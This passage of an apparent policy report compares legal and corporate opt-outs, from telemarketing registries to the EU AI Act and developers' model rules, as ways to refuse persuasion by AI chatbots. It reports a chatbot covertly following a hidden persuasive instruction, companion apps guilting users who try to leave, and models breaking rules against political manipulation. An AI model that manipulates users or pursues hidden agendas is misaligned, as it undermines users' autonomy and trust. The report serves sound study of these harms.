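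The usual way to rebut the presumption of undue influence is to show that the weaker party had independent advice. The House of Lords set out what this involves in Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (2001), a group of cases mostly about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. A solicitor should see the wife without her husband, explain the documents and the risks in plain language, make clear that she has a choice, and check that she wants to go ahead. Even good advice is not conclusive, because a person may fully understand a bad bargain and still sign it under someone's influence.

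Adviser models offer something similar to a solicitor's advice for far less money, though a solicitor owes duties to the client and can be sued for neglecting them. The legal remedy is also limited when persuasion changes an opinion, because a court can return a house or cancel a loan but cannot restore a person's earlier view of basic income.

### Whether skill has ever counted

In most of these cases, the result depended on where the listener was, how much she relied on the persuader, or whether she had refused. Judges have sometimes mentioned the persuader's skill, but skill alone has not decided a leading case.

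The Supreme Court came close to addressing skilled persuasion in Packer Corp. v. Utah (1932), which the justices later quoted in Lehman. It upheld a state ban on cigarette advertisements on billboards and streetcars, and repeated a Utah court's complaint that people had such messages thrust upon them "by all the arts and devices that skill can produce". But Utah allowed the same companies to advertise in newspapers and magazines, presumably with the same skill. The difference was that people chose to open those publications.

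The Greek courts relied on skill much more openly. They convicted Kokkinakis for skilfully explaining scripture to a woman who could not answer him, and one of the air force officers for "skilful" discussions with the airman Antoniadis and a "skilful analysis" of doctrine with Zounara. The European Court upheld the officer's punishment over Antoniadis but rejected it over Zounara. The officer's abilities were the same in both cases, so the difference must be explained by his rank rather than his skill. The European Court's judgments therefore give little support to the moral case against persuaders with a large advantage in skill.

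The law of undue influence comes closest to treating excessive persuasion as a wrong in itself. In Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District (1966), two school officials came to the flat of a California teacher who had been arrested and had not slept for about forty hours. They told him to resign at once or face dismissal and publicity, and said there was no time to consult a lawyer. He resigned, but tried to withdraw his resignation after a court dismissed the criminal charges. The appeal court let his claim go ahead. It described undue influence as persuasion that overcomes the will without convincing the judgement, and said this could happen even without a relationship of trust.

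The court's list of signs of excessive pressure included an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, several persuaders against one person, and the absence of advisers, but not eloquence. A chatbot that urged a tired user to sign a loan at two in the morning, and discouraged her from waiting until she could ask someone, would show several of these signs even if it argued badly. It might be far more persuasive if it instead gave her dozens of accurate facts in fifteen minutes and told her to decide the next day, yet it would then show hardly any of the signs.

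Persuasive skill could still matter indirectly. The airmen won protection because they found it hard to withdraw from a conversation, and the court in Odorizzi asked whether pressure had overcome a man's will. If an AI system became so good at talking people out of leaving that few could leave, its users could make the same complaint even though no one outranked them. They would need evidence that people had tried to stop and could not, such as the records of goodbyes researchers collected from companion apps.

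## How existing opt-outs from marketing and profiling have worked

Rulings such as Rowan allow governments to give people a legal right to refuse, but a refusal helps only if callers and companies obey it. Since 2003, people in various countries have gained ways to refuse sales calls, marketing emails, betting sites, targeted adverts and personalised feeds. Some of these refusals work well and others hardly at all, depending largely on who has to act, how long the refusal lasts, what it doesn't cover and who enforces it.

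### Sales calls

The US National Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003, lists telephone numbers that most companies may not call to sell things. People register a number once, for free, and companies must remove newly listed numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days. Registrations originally lasted five years, but Congress has since made them permanent, so a number stays on the list until its owner deletes it or the phone company disconnects and reassigns it.

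The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that runs the registry, reports in its *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) that the list held 258.5 million numbers at the end of September 2025. The agency received 2.6 million complaints in the year to that date, a quarter more than the year before but about half as many as in 2021. Almost all of the recent rise came from complaints about robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice. Complaints about live callers rose by only 5 per cent. Sales robocalls are illegal even to numbers not on the list, unless the person has agreed to them in writing, so the robocallers were already ignoring another rule.

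Complaints are an imperfect measure, because the FTC does not verify them and some people stop complaining when it seems pointless. But in an early 2004 Harris poll, 92 per cent of people who had joined the registry said they were getting fewer sales calls.

The FTC has filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted calls since 2003 and collected nearly $400 million. Robocall complaints remain well below their 2017 peak, which the agency partly credits to its pursuit of the internet phone companies that carry illegal calls. One such company may serve many callers, so pursuing it is more efficient than pursuing any one caller.

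Before 2003, people had to refuse telemarketing calls one company at a time, and each company kept its own list. In *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why this had failed. Every company could call once before a person could refuse. Companies often ignored refusals, and people could not check whether a company had taken them off its list. Anyone who wanted to prove a violation needed her own records of who had called and what she had told them. The court thought these faults were inherent in the arrangement and that publicity would not have cured them. A separate opt-out setting in every chatbot would have most of the same faults.

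The telemarketers also argued that people could rely on caller ID and call-blocking devices. The court answered that this would make people pay for their own protection and compete in an arms race with the industry. The same objection applies to adviser models if users have to find and pay for them.

The Tenth Circuit upheld the Do Not Call registry under the First Amendment mainly because it restricts only sales calls, protects the home, blocks many unwanted calls and leaves the choice to each person. The court called it "opt-in" because people choose to join the list, but in this report's terms it is an opt-out.

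Campaigns, charities and pollsters may still call numbers on the Do Not Call registry. Telemarketers argued in court that these exemptions left the registry too incomplete to be constitutional. The court disagreed, because Congress had found that sales calls were a far bigger problem than political or charitable ones, and governments have more freedom to regulate advertising than other speech. A registry that blocked political calls would probably face a stricter test. The American opt-out scheme with the best record therefore doesn't help people who want to refuse persuasion by a campaign's AI.

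### Artificial voices and political messages

Another American law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, does bind campaigns. It bars most calls to mobile phones in a recorded or artificial voice, including political ones, unless the person has agreed beforehand. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled on 8 February that AI-generated voices count as artificial. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the rule applies even when a live person controls the voice during the call.

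This ruling depends on how a message sounds, not who composed it. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that it does not require consent for text written by AI. The AI systems that outdid champion debaters used only text. Under the ruling, a canvasser may also read an AI's arguments aloud without consent. Campaigns can text most voters without asking, because the Supreme Court narrowed the legal definition of an automatic dialler in 2021.

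In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded and AI voices on mobile phones without prior consent. The group offered limits on the number of calls and a way to opt out, according to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). It argued that the change would let campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to the Associated Press story *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (ABC News, 2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". An FCC spokesperson said in October that the agency had no plans to move the petition towards an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). If the FCC granted the petition,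 an opt-in would become an opt-out, and every campaign could call people once before they had a chance to refuse, the same flaw that made the old company lists so weak.

The FCC has also narrowed some refusals. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, by the law firm Wiley, describes new rules that take effect on 25 November 2026. When someone replies "stop" to an informational message, such as a delivery notice, the sender may treat this as a refusal of that category of message only. A refusal of marketing still covers all marketing from the same caller. Callers may also name one method of refusal, such as a key press, a standard word or a website, and disregard refusals made any other way. Previously they had to accept any reasonable method. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a company could ignore a user who asked in her own words for the persuasion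 to stop.

### Marketing emails

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets Americans refuse marketing emails from one sender at a time. Every commercial email must include a working way to opt out. The sender must comply within ten business days and may not charge a fee, and the opt-out does not expire. Political emails are exempt because the Act covers only commercial messages. European law instead generally requires companies to get consent before they market by email, except to existing customers about similar products.

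Congress asked the FTC whether to set up a Do Not Email registry as well, and in 2004 the agency advised against it. Senders can easily disguise who they are, and the FTC expected spammers to use the registry as a list of working addresses. A public register is therefore useful only against persuaders whom regulators can identify, which would exclude foreign influence operations that run chatbots. It also needs a way to check names without revealing them.

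Email providers have since done more for recipients. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to offer one-click unsubscribing and to honour it within two days. A company that disobeys risks having its messages sent to the spam folder, a penalty that takes effect sooner than a possible lawsuit. Providers can impose this because they deliver the sender's messages to the reader. With a chatbot, the company best placed to block the persuasion may also profit from it.

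### Gambling self-exclusion

GAMSTOP is a free British service for people who want to stop gambling online. Users give their name, date of birth and contact details and exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years. Since March 2020, every online gambling company with a British licence has had to refuse users' bets and stop marketing to them. Users cannot cancel early. When the period ends, the exclusion continues until they ask GAMSTOP to lift it and wait another 24 hours.

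GAMSTOP protects people from their own later decisions as well as from gambling companies. Most users who took part in an evaluation for GAMSTOP in 2021 said they had stopped gambling or cut down. But people who sign up already want to stop, and the results were self-reported, so the service may have caused only part of the reported change.

Relapse is common among people who sign up to be excluded from gambling sites. When Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff surveyed Swedish online gamblers in 2020, more than a third of those who had joined Spelpaus, Sweden's self-exclusion register, said they had gambled while excluded. Unlicensed foreign sites make this easy, and some sites advertise that they are "not on GAMSTOP", the British register, to reach people who are trying to quit. An opt-out that binds only licensed companies can drive some of its users towards worse ones.

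Someone who fears that a persuasive AI would talk her out of a refusal needs a delay before she can reverse it, like GAMSTOP's. Five years would be too long to shut out political argument, given what she might miss. But even a 24-hour wait would stop a chatbot from regaining her permission in the same conversation in which she refused it.

### The right to object to profiling

Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, lets people object when a company uses their personal data for direct marketing or related profiling. The company must then stop, and it cannot weigh the objection against its own interests, as it can with many other uses of data. British regulators count messages from political parties and charities as direct marketing, so in Britain this right covers campaigns that the American registry exempts.

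Article 22 covers less persuasion than Article 21. It protects people from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a chatbot persuades a woman to take out a loan, the decision to borrow is hers, so Article 22 would usually not apply. Article 21 would let her stop the lender from using her data to choose its sales pitch. The chatbot could still make a pitch without her data, and in most experiments basic personal data added little to AI's persuasive effect.

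Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner, tested Article 21 by suing Meta in 2022 after the company would not stop using her data to target adverts on Facebook. Meta argued that its adverts were not direct marketing to an individual because it aimed them at groups of at least 100 people, according to Computing's *Facebook agrees to halt personalised ads for UK woman after legal challenge*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, intervened and argued that she had an absolute right to object. In its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025), the ICO added that organisations must give users a clear way to opt out.

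Meta settled in March 2025, before trial. According to O'Carroll's statement, quoted on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, the company agreed to show her no direct marketing adverts on Facebook. CPO Magazine notes that the settlement applied only to her. O'Carroll had spent more than two years enforcing a right that had existed since 2018, and other users gained a regulator's opinion but no judgment they could rely on. A company whose chatbot tailors its argument to each user would find it harder to claim that it was addressing a group.

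### Signals, prompts and defaults

Around 2010, browser makers began to offer Do Not Track, a setting that sends each website a request not to track the user from site to site. Most sites ignored it. No law required them to comply, and advertisers and privacy campaigners could not agree on what the request meant. When Microsoft turned the setting on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed the user's choice. Apple removed it from its browser in 2019 because trackers could use it to help tell users apart.

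Global Privacy Control, which appeared in 2020, sends a very similar signal. The main difference is that California and about a dozen other American states legally require companies to treat such a signal as a refusal to let them sell personal data or use it for targeted advertising. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Later cases suggest that some companies still do not comply. The signal also protects only people whose browser sends it, but a Californian law will require browsers to offer the setting from January 2027.

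iPhone users could already refuse advertising tracking in a settings menu, but most had left it on. In April 2021 Apple began requiring each app to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, so tracking was off by default. The analytics firm Flurry's early estimates were that about a quarter of users or fewer agreed to it. Meta told investors that the change would cost it around $10 billion in 2022.

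People's views on privacy probably did not change much in those few weeks, so most of the difference must have come from the new default and the direct question. Apple also made refusals last. An app can show the prompt only once unless the user reinstalls the app, and a user can refuse all apps in advance with one setting.

Apple could enforce these refusals because it controls the advertising identifier in each phone, which an app cannot read without permission. It has less control over other ways of recognising a phone. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found that some still collected enough information about a device to identify it. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 for how it imposed the scheme on other companies. A private firm that enforces refusals may also be influenced by the interests of its own advertising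 business.

### Feeds that do not rely on profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that is not based on profiling. Meta offered one on Facebook and Instagram, but each app switched users back to the profiled feed after they moved around in it or reopened it, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

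In a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. The option of a feed not based on profiling was not easy enough to reach on the Android app and in several sections of Facebook and Instagram (European Audiovisual Observatory). The court ordered Meta to make the option directly accessible for each type of content and to stop resetting people's choices (DLA Piper, 2025).

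Meta had two weeks to make the changes, in time for the Dutch general election of 29 October. It said it could not meet the deadline and won a delay, according to EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025). Dutch users got the new interface in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal again sided with Bits of Freedom, and the maximum penalty for non-compliance has risen from €5 million to €10 million. Bits of Freedom did better than O'Carroll in one respect, because its case changed the product for every Dutch user. But the change came too late for voters who wanted to refuse profiling during the campaign.

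Turning off personalised ranking may do little to change what people think. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. People may still want the option for privacy or to spend less time scrolling.

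China has required a similar option since March 2022. Companies must offer a convenient way to switch off personalised recommendations and must comply immediately when a user does so. Users can also choose or delete the labels that a company's algorithm has given them. But the same regulations require platforms to promote "mainstream values", including on their home pages and in lists of popular searches, and users cannot opt out of this state-mandated content.

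### Targeted political adverts

In October 2025 the EU made targeted political advertising online opt-in. Advertisers may use people's personal data to target them only with their separate and explicit consent. Even with consent, advertisers may not profile people using sensitive characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin.

Google and Meta responded by ending paid political advertising in the EU, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The rule was meant to give each person a choice, but it led the companies to remove that choice for everyone. People who would have refused targeted political adverts no longer see them on these platforms, but small parties and campaigning charities have lost an inexpensive way to reach people who might have welcomed the adverts. Parties can still post without paying, and the platforms' feeds still determine who sees those posts.

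Chatbot companies might react in the same way. If honouring each user's refusal of political argument proved expensive or legally risky, a company could make its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The voter who wanted help with a judicial race would then lose that help because other people had a right to refuse.

### Asking again and charging for refusal

Many companies respond to a refusal by asking again. Suppose an app asks a user every day for permission to use her data, and each time there is a 1 per cent chance that she is tired or distracted enough to agree. The chance that she agrees at least once within a year is 97 per cent. If the app could ask only once a year, the chance would be 1 per cent.

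Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a few dominant companies, called gatekeepers, need a user's consent for some uses of her data, such as combining it across different services. If she refuses or later withdraws consent, the company may not ask again for the same purpose more than once within a year. The European Commission enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The limit on repeat requests would not cover a chatbot that asked her every morning whether she would like to hear about basic income, because that is not a request to use her data.

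A company can also charge users for opting out. In November 2023 Meta began offering EU users a choice between personalised adverts and a subscription without adverts, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. Critics call this "pay or consent". A year later Meta cut the price and added a free version with less personalised adverts. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for the original offer, because users had no free alternative that used less of their data. In December 2025 Meta agreed to give EU users a new choice between sharing all their data and sharing less of it, with less personalised adverts.

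Britain has been more accommodating. After O'Carroll's settlement, Meta introduced a British subscription at £2.99 a month on the web or £3.99 on a phone. Slaughter and May's *Targeted ads in the line of fire* finds a tension in the ICO's guidance. The regulator holds that people must be able to object to direct marketing free of charge, but it also allows an objection to work like a withdrawal of consent under a pay-or-consent scheme. Someone who objected might then have to leave or pay about £36 a year on the web, even though the right to object is supposed to be absolute.

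Few people pay to avoid tracking. noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings complaints against schemes that charge for this, cites figures suggesting that about 99.9 per cent of people accept tracking when the alternative is a fee, whereas only 3 to 10 per cent say they want it. noyb has reason to choose striking figures, but even with a much smaller gap, consent under such a scheme would be weak evidence of what people want. A chatbot company could similarly promote products and causes in its free version and charge for a version that does not. Poorer users, including people seeking help with their debts, would then be exposed to the most persuasion.

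In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to let people refuse tracking with a single click and then wait at least six months before asking again. They would also have to obey automatic signals from browsers, so something like Global Privacy Control would become binding across the EU, though media companies would be exempt. The package would weaken Article 22 by making it easier to justify fully automated decisions in contracts, but it would keep the absolute right to object to direct marketing. The existing rules continue to apply until the European Parliament and national governments adopt a text.

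### What successful refusals had in common

| Scheme | If a person does nothing | How long a refusal lasts | Main gap | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Call Registry | Companies may call | Until she deletes it or someone else gets the number | Political and charity calls | FTC |
| CAN-SPAM unsubscribe | Companies may write | Indefinitely, for one sender | Political emails | FTC |
| GAMSTOP | Companies may take her bets | At least the period she chose | Unlicensed sites | Gambling Commission |
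| GDPR objection to marketing | Companies may profile her if they have a legal basis | Indefinitely, for one company | Marketing that uses no personal data | Data protection regulators and courts |
| Do Not Track | Sites may track | While the setting is on | No duty to obey | Nobody |
| Global Privacy Control | Sites may track | While the setting is on | Places without a binding law | State regulators |
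| Apple's tracking prompt | Apps may not track | Until she changes it or reinstalls the app | Other ways of identifying a phone | Apple |
| EU feed option | The feed uses her profile | On Meta's Dutch apps, until she changes it | Smaller platforms | European Commission and courts |

Changing the default had the largest effect on behaviour, as Apple's app-tracking prompt shows. But Apple changed the wording and the technology at the same time, so the default may explain only part of the effect.

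When people had to opt out themselves, they fared better if one request applied to many companies. The FTC had already tried separate opt-outs for each company before it set up the Do Not Call registry, which makes this one of the better comparisons available. Do Not Track also sent one request to every site, but it failed because no site had to obey it. Global Privacy Control is a very similar signal that has legal force in some states. The contrast between the two is good evidence that a refusal needs either legal force or an intermediary, such as Apple, that can block companies that ignore it.

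The opt-outs that worked also stayed in force without further effort, and people did not have to enforce them alone. Bits of Freedom and the FTC could act for millions of people, most of whom would never have hired a lawyer to challenge a social media feed or a telemarketing call.

People can tell more easily when a company ignores an opt-out from sales calls than one from profiling. A woman on the registry knows a company has ignored her request when it calls, so she can report it. She cannot see whether a company has stopped profiling her, and O'Carroll needed a lawsuit to get an answer. Unrequested political argument from a chatbot falls between the two, since she could report a long speech about basic income but might miss a slanted sentence in her budget.

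## What AI laws and company rules let people refuse

Lawmakers designed most of those opt-outs for phone calls, emails and feeds. Few rules written for AI give people a more direct way to refuse, such as the power to tell a chatbot to stop arguing. Most either forbid a kind of influence or require a company to disclose something, and they protect a person equally whether or not she has refused persuasion.

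### Manipulation that causes harm

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when three conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

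The European Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban applies to companies that build AI systems and companies that deploy them. The law firm Freshfields notes that a likely effect is enough, so nobody has to prove that a company meant to distort behaviour.

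This ban probably wouldn't cover the budget chatbot. Its hidden instruction looks deceptive, but it moved opinion by only about a point, and a new view of basic income is not a significant harm. The ban would be much easier to apply to a chatbot that frightened the same woman into taking out a ruinous loan, because the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the part of the Act that explains the ban, lists serious damage to financial interests alongside damage to physical and psychological health.

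*Significant Harm in EU Law*, a workshop paper on voice assistants, points out that the Act does not define how much harm is significant. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* (2025) also argues that the Act's definitions are too imprecise to hold anyone to account, and calls for independent bodies to audit systems in real time.

Sharper definitions would make the ban easier to enforce but would not give people a right to decline. In its guidelines, the Commission deliberately leaves lawful persuasion outside the ban, so an honest chatbot that keeps arguing after its user has said no does not break Article 5. Lawmakers added two more bans to the article in 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these concern AI-made sexual images.

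In a non-binding declaration of February 2019, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, warned that personalised persuasion by algorithms could affect people's "cognitive autonomy". It urged governments to hold public debates about where persuasion becomes manipulation.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds countries that ratify it. Article 5 requires them to take measures that seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. A government could meet that duty by creating a right to decline persuasion, but it could instead offer media literacy lessons. Because the convention leaves that choice to governments, a person could not rely on it to make a chatbot stop trying to persuade them.

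### Being told that the speaker is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the duty covers chatbots, agents and avatars. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

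The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending regulation had postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but it did not change this date, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Companies with older generative systems got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this extra time did not apply to the disclosure duty.

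The duty addresses the problem that members of r/changemyview had, but it does not require a company to disclose which side its chatbot will argue for or who wrote its instructions. In most experiments, knowing that a speaker was an AI did little to make people harder to persuade.

California has had a narrower disclosure law since July 2019. It forbids anyone to mislead people into thinking a bot is human in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. A company or campaign that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers political persuasion, which the American telemarketing registry exempts, but it does not limit how long a disclosed bot may keep arguing with someone.

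### Leaving, or asking for a person

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to say that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Users injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

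An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to prevent AI companions from giving unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that requirement. A companion that makes an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye would therefore comply with the law as long as the adult knows it is an AI.

China's draft rules on human-like AI services, which the country's internet regulator first published in December 2025, require providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to leave and not to obstruct users who want to. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly. The draft also bans using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, and requires a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

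This comes close to the rule that research on companion apps points towards, in which a user's first refusal takes effect. But the exit ends the whole service, so a user cannot use it to turn off the companion's opinions and keep the companion. Chinese rules also require AI services to uphold the state's "core socialist values", which users cannot decline.

Customers in some countries can refuse to deal with an AI and still get the service. Since June 2026, EU law has let people who buy financial services online ask for a human if the company uses a chatbot or similar tool. They can ask before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A Spanish law of December 2025 gives customers of large companies and essential services a right to speak to a person, and companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

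These rights help people who are close to being a captive audience, such as a borrower who can otherwise discuss a loan only with the lender's chatbot. The human she reaches may also try to sell her the loan, perhaps by reading out arguments that an AI wrote. But that person would type or talk at human speed, and slower replies were part of what removed AI's lead over debaters. Neither law helps the employee who can ask about her pay only through a chatbot, since she is not a customer.

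### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which comes closer to protecting refusals. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and profiling. The European Parliament and national governments have not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

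The proposal includes a blacklist of ten deceptive designs. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, the list in the leaked draft included presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they had already made. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) confirms that the published version would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions.

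Another clause could extend this protection to conversations in which nobody buys anything. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. If so, leaving a companion app is also such a decision, and the app's maker must not keep pressing the user to reverse it. Courts would have to decide whether one remark meant to make the user feel guilty counts as pressure, but a companion that argued every time the user said goodbye would be hard to defend.

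Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch them off by default, but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group EDRi, finds this hard to accept. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred an opt-in, though people who answer such consultations are rarely typical of the public.

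A separate article on profiling would ban companies from aiming adverts at minors or using sensitive data, such as health or religion, to choose an audience. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article leaves this out. Debt is not among the sensitive categories, so the article would not stop a lender from targeting the woman with the budget. She might have a better case under the proposal's general ban on unfair practices, which would take account of a serious misfortune that impairs a consumer's judgment.

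The proposal covers only what businesses do to consumers for commercial reasons. It would probably not apply to a political party's chatbot, or to a company's chatbot that volunteers opinions on tax without selling anything.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, from September 2026, would put more of the burden on companies. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to keep them from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider could test for a harm that may only appear over time. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

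### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have written rules that come closer than most laws to covering the budget chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars a model from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by manipulation, selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts. It also bars the model from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, though the model may write persuasive political material for a general audience.

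Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further in protecting users' reasoning. Claude may influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses. It should be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions through reasoning. One test the constitution gives for manipulation is whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out.

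Both companies rank instructions, so a business that deploys a model can usually override what a user asks for, within limits the developer sets. Anthropic, for example, forbids businesses to use Claude to manipulate users against their interests or to make it deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks. But neither company's published limits include a general right to turn off honest argument. If a user tells a shop's chatbot to stop recommending the extended warranty, and the shop has told it to mention the warranty, the chatbot may well follow the shop's instruction.

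Models also break their developers' rules. Velez and colleagues' chatbot ran partly on Anthropic's models and still followed its hidden instruction, though people could reasonably disagree about whether such a mild instruction violated Anthropic's constitution.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance more systematically. It used one model to write test questions for each of a developer's published rules, and other models to judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 79 per cent of the time on average, but did worse on the rule against political manipulation. The judges sometimes misread the rules. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule on emergencies called for generic advice. The companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date, but they still give reason to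 doubt that a published rule describes what a model does.

Companies also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. When a model approaches the threshold, the company reviews it and adds safeguards. A single user's objection to being persuaded would not come close to triggering this process.

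Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company could not release a model that it still rated a high risk for persuasion after adding safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. It said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

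OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, since persuasion is harder to contain through release decisions than, say, help with making a biological weapon. But users had no say in it. In Hohfeld's terms, they have no immunity, because the company can rewrite its own rules. A consumer regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but the company can avoid this by changing the promise first.

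### Off switches and advertising controls

Some products let users turn something off, usually a feature or a use of data. Each of these settings still leaves some way to persuade the user.

| Control | What it turns off | What it leaves on |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's "Block AI enhancements" | The browser's own generative AI features, including later ones, and prompts to try them | AI on the websites she visits |
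| DuckDuckGo's no-AI search page | AI answers, the link to a chatbot and many AI-made images | AI-written pages among the results |
| Google's "Web" filter | AI summaries in that search | AI summaries in her next ordinary search |
| ChatGPT's advert personalisation setting | Adverts based on past chats and memory | Adverts that match the current conversation |
| ChatGPT's memory settings | Use of earlier conversations | Use of anything she says in this one |

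In February 2026, Mozilla added a switch to Firefox that blocks the browser's AI features. It is the best designed of these controls because it also covers future AI features and stops the browser from prompting users again. Users can also refuse an unwelcome feature and keep using the browser. But Mozilla controls only its own software, so the switch doesn't affect what a chatbot writes when a user opens its website.

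OpenAI began testing adverts in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let advertisers influence those answers. Free users could turn the adverts off in exchange for fewer messages a day, while subscribers to the more expensive plans saw none. The option for free users is a milder version of "pay or consent", because a person who refuses loses part of the service instead of paying a fee. If OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, a labelled advert is easier to ignore than the sales talk in the bookshop experiment, where the chatbot itself did the persuading.

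Anthropic said the same month that Claude would carry no adverts, but added that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision. Meta gives people less choice. Since December 2025 it has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose posts and adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The practice did not cover the EU, Britain or South Korea at launch. People elsewhere could avoid it only by not using the assistant.

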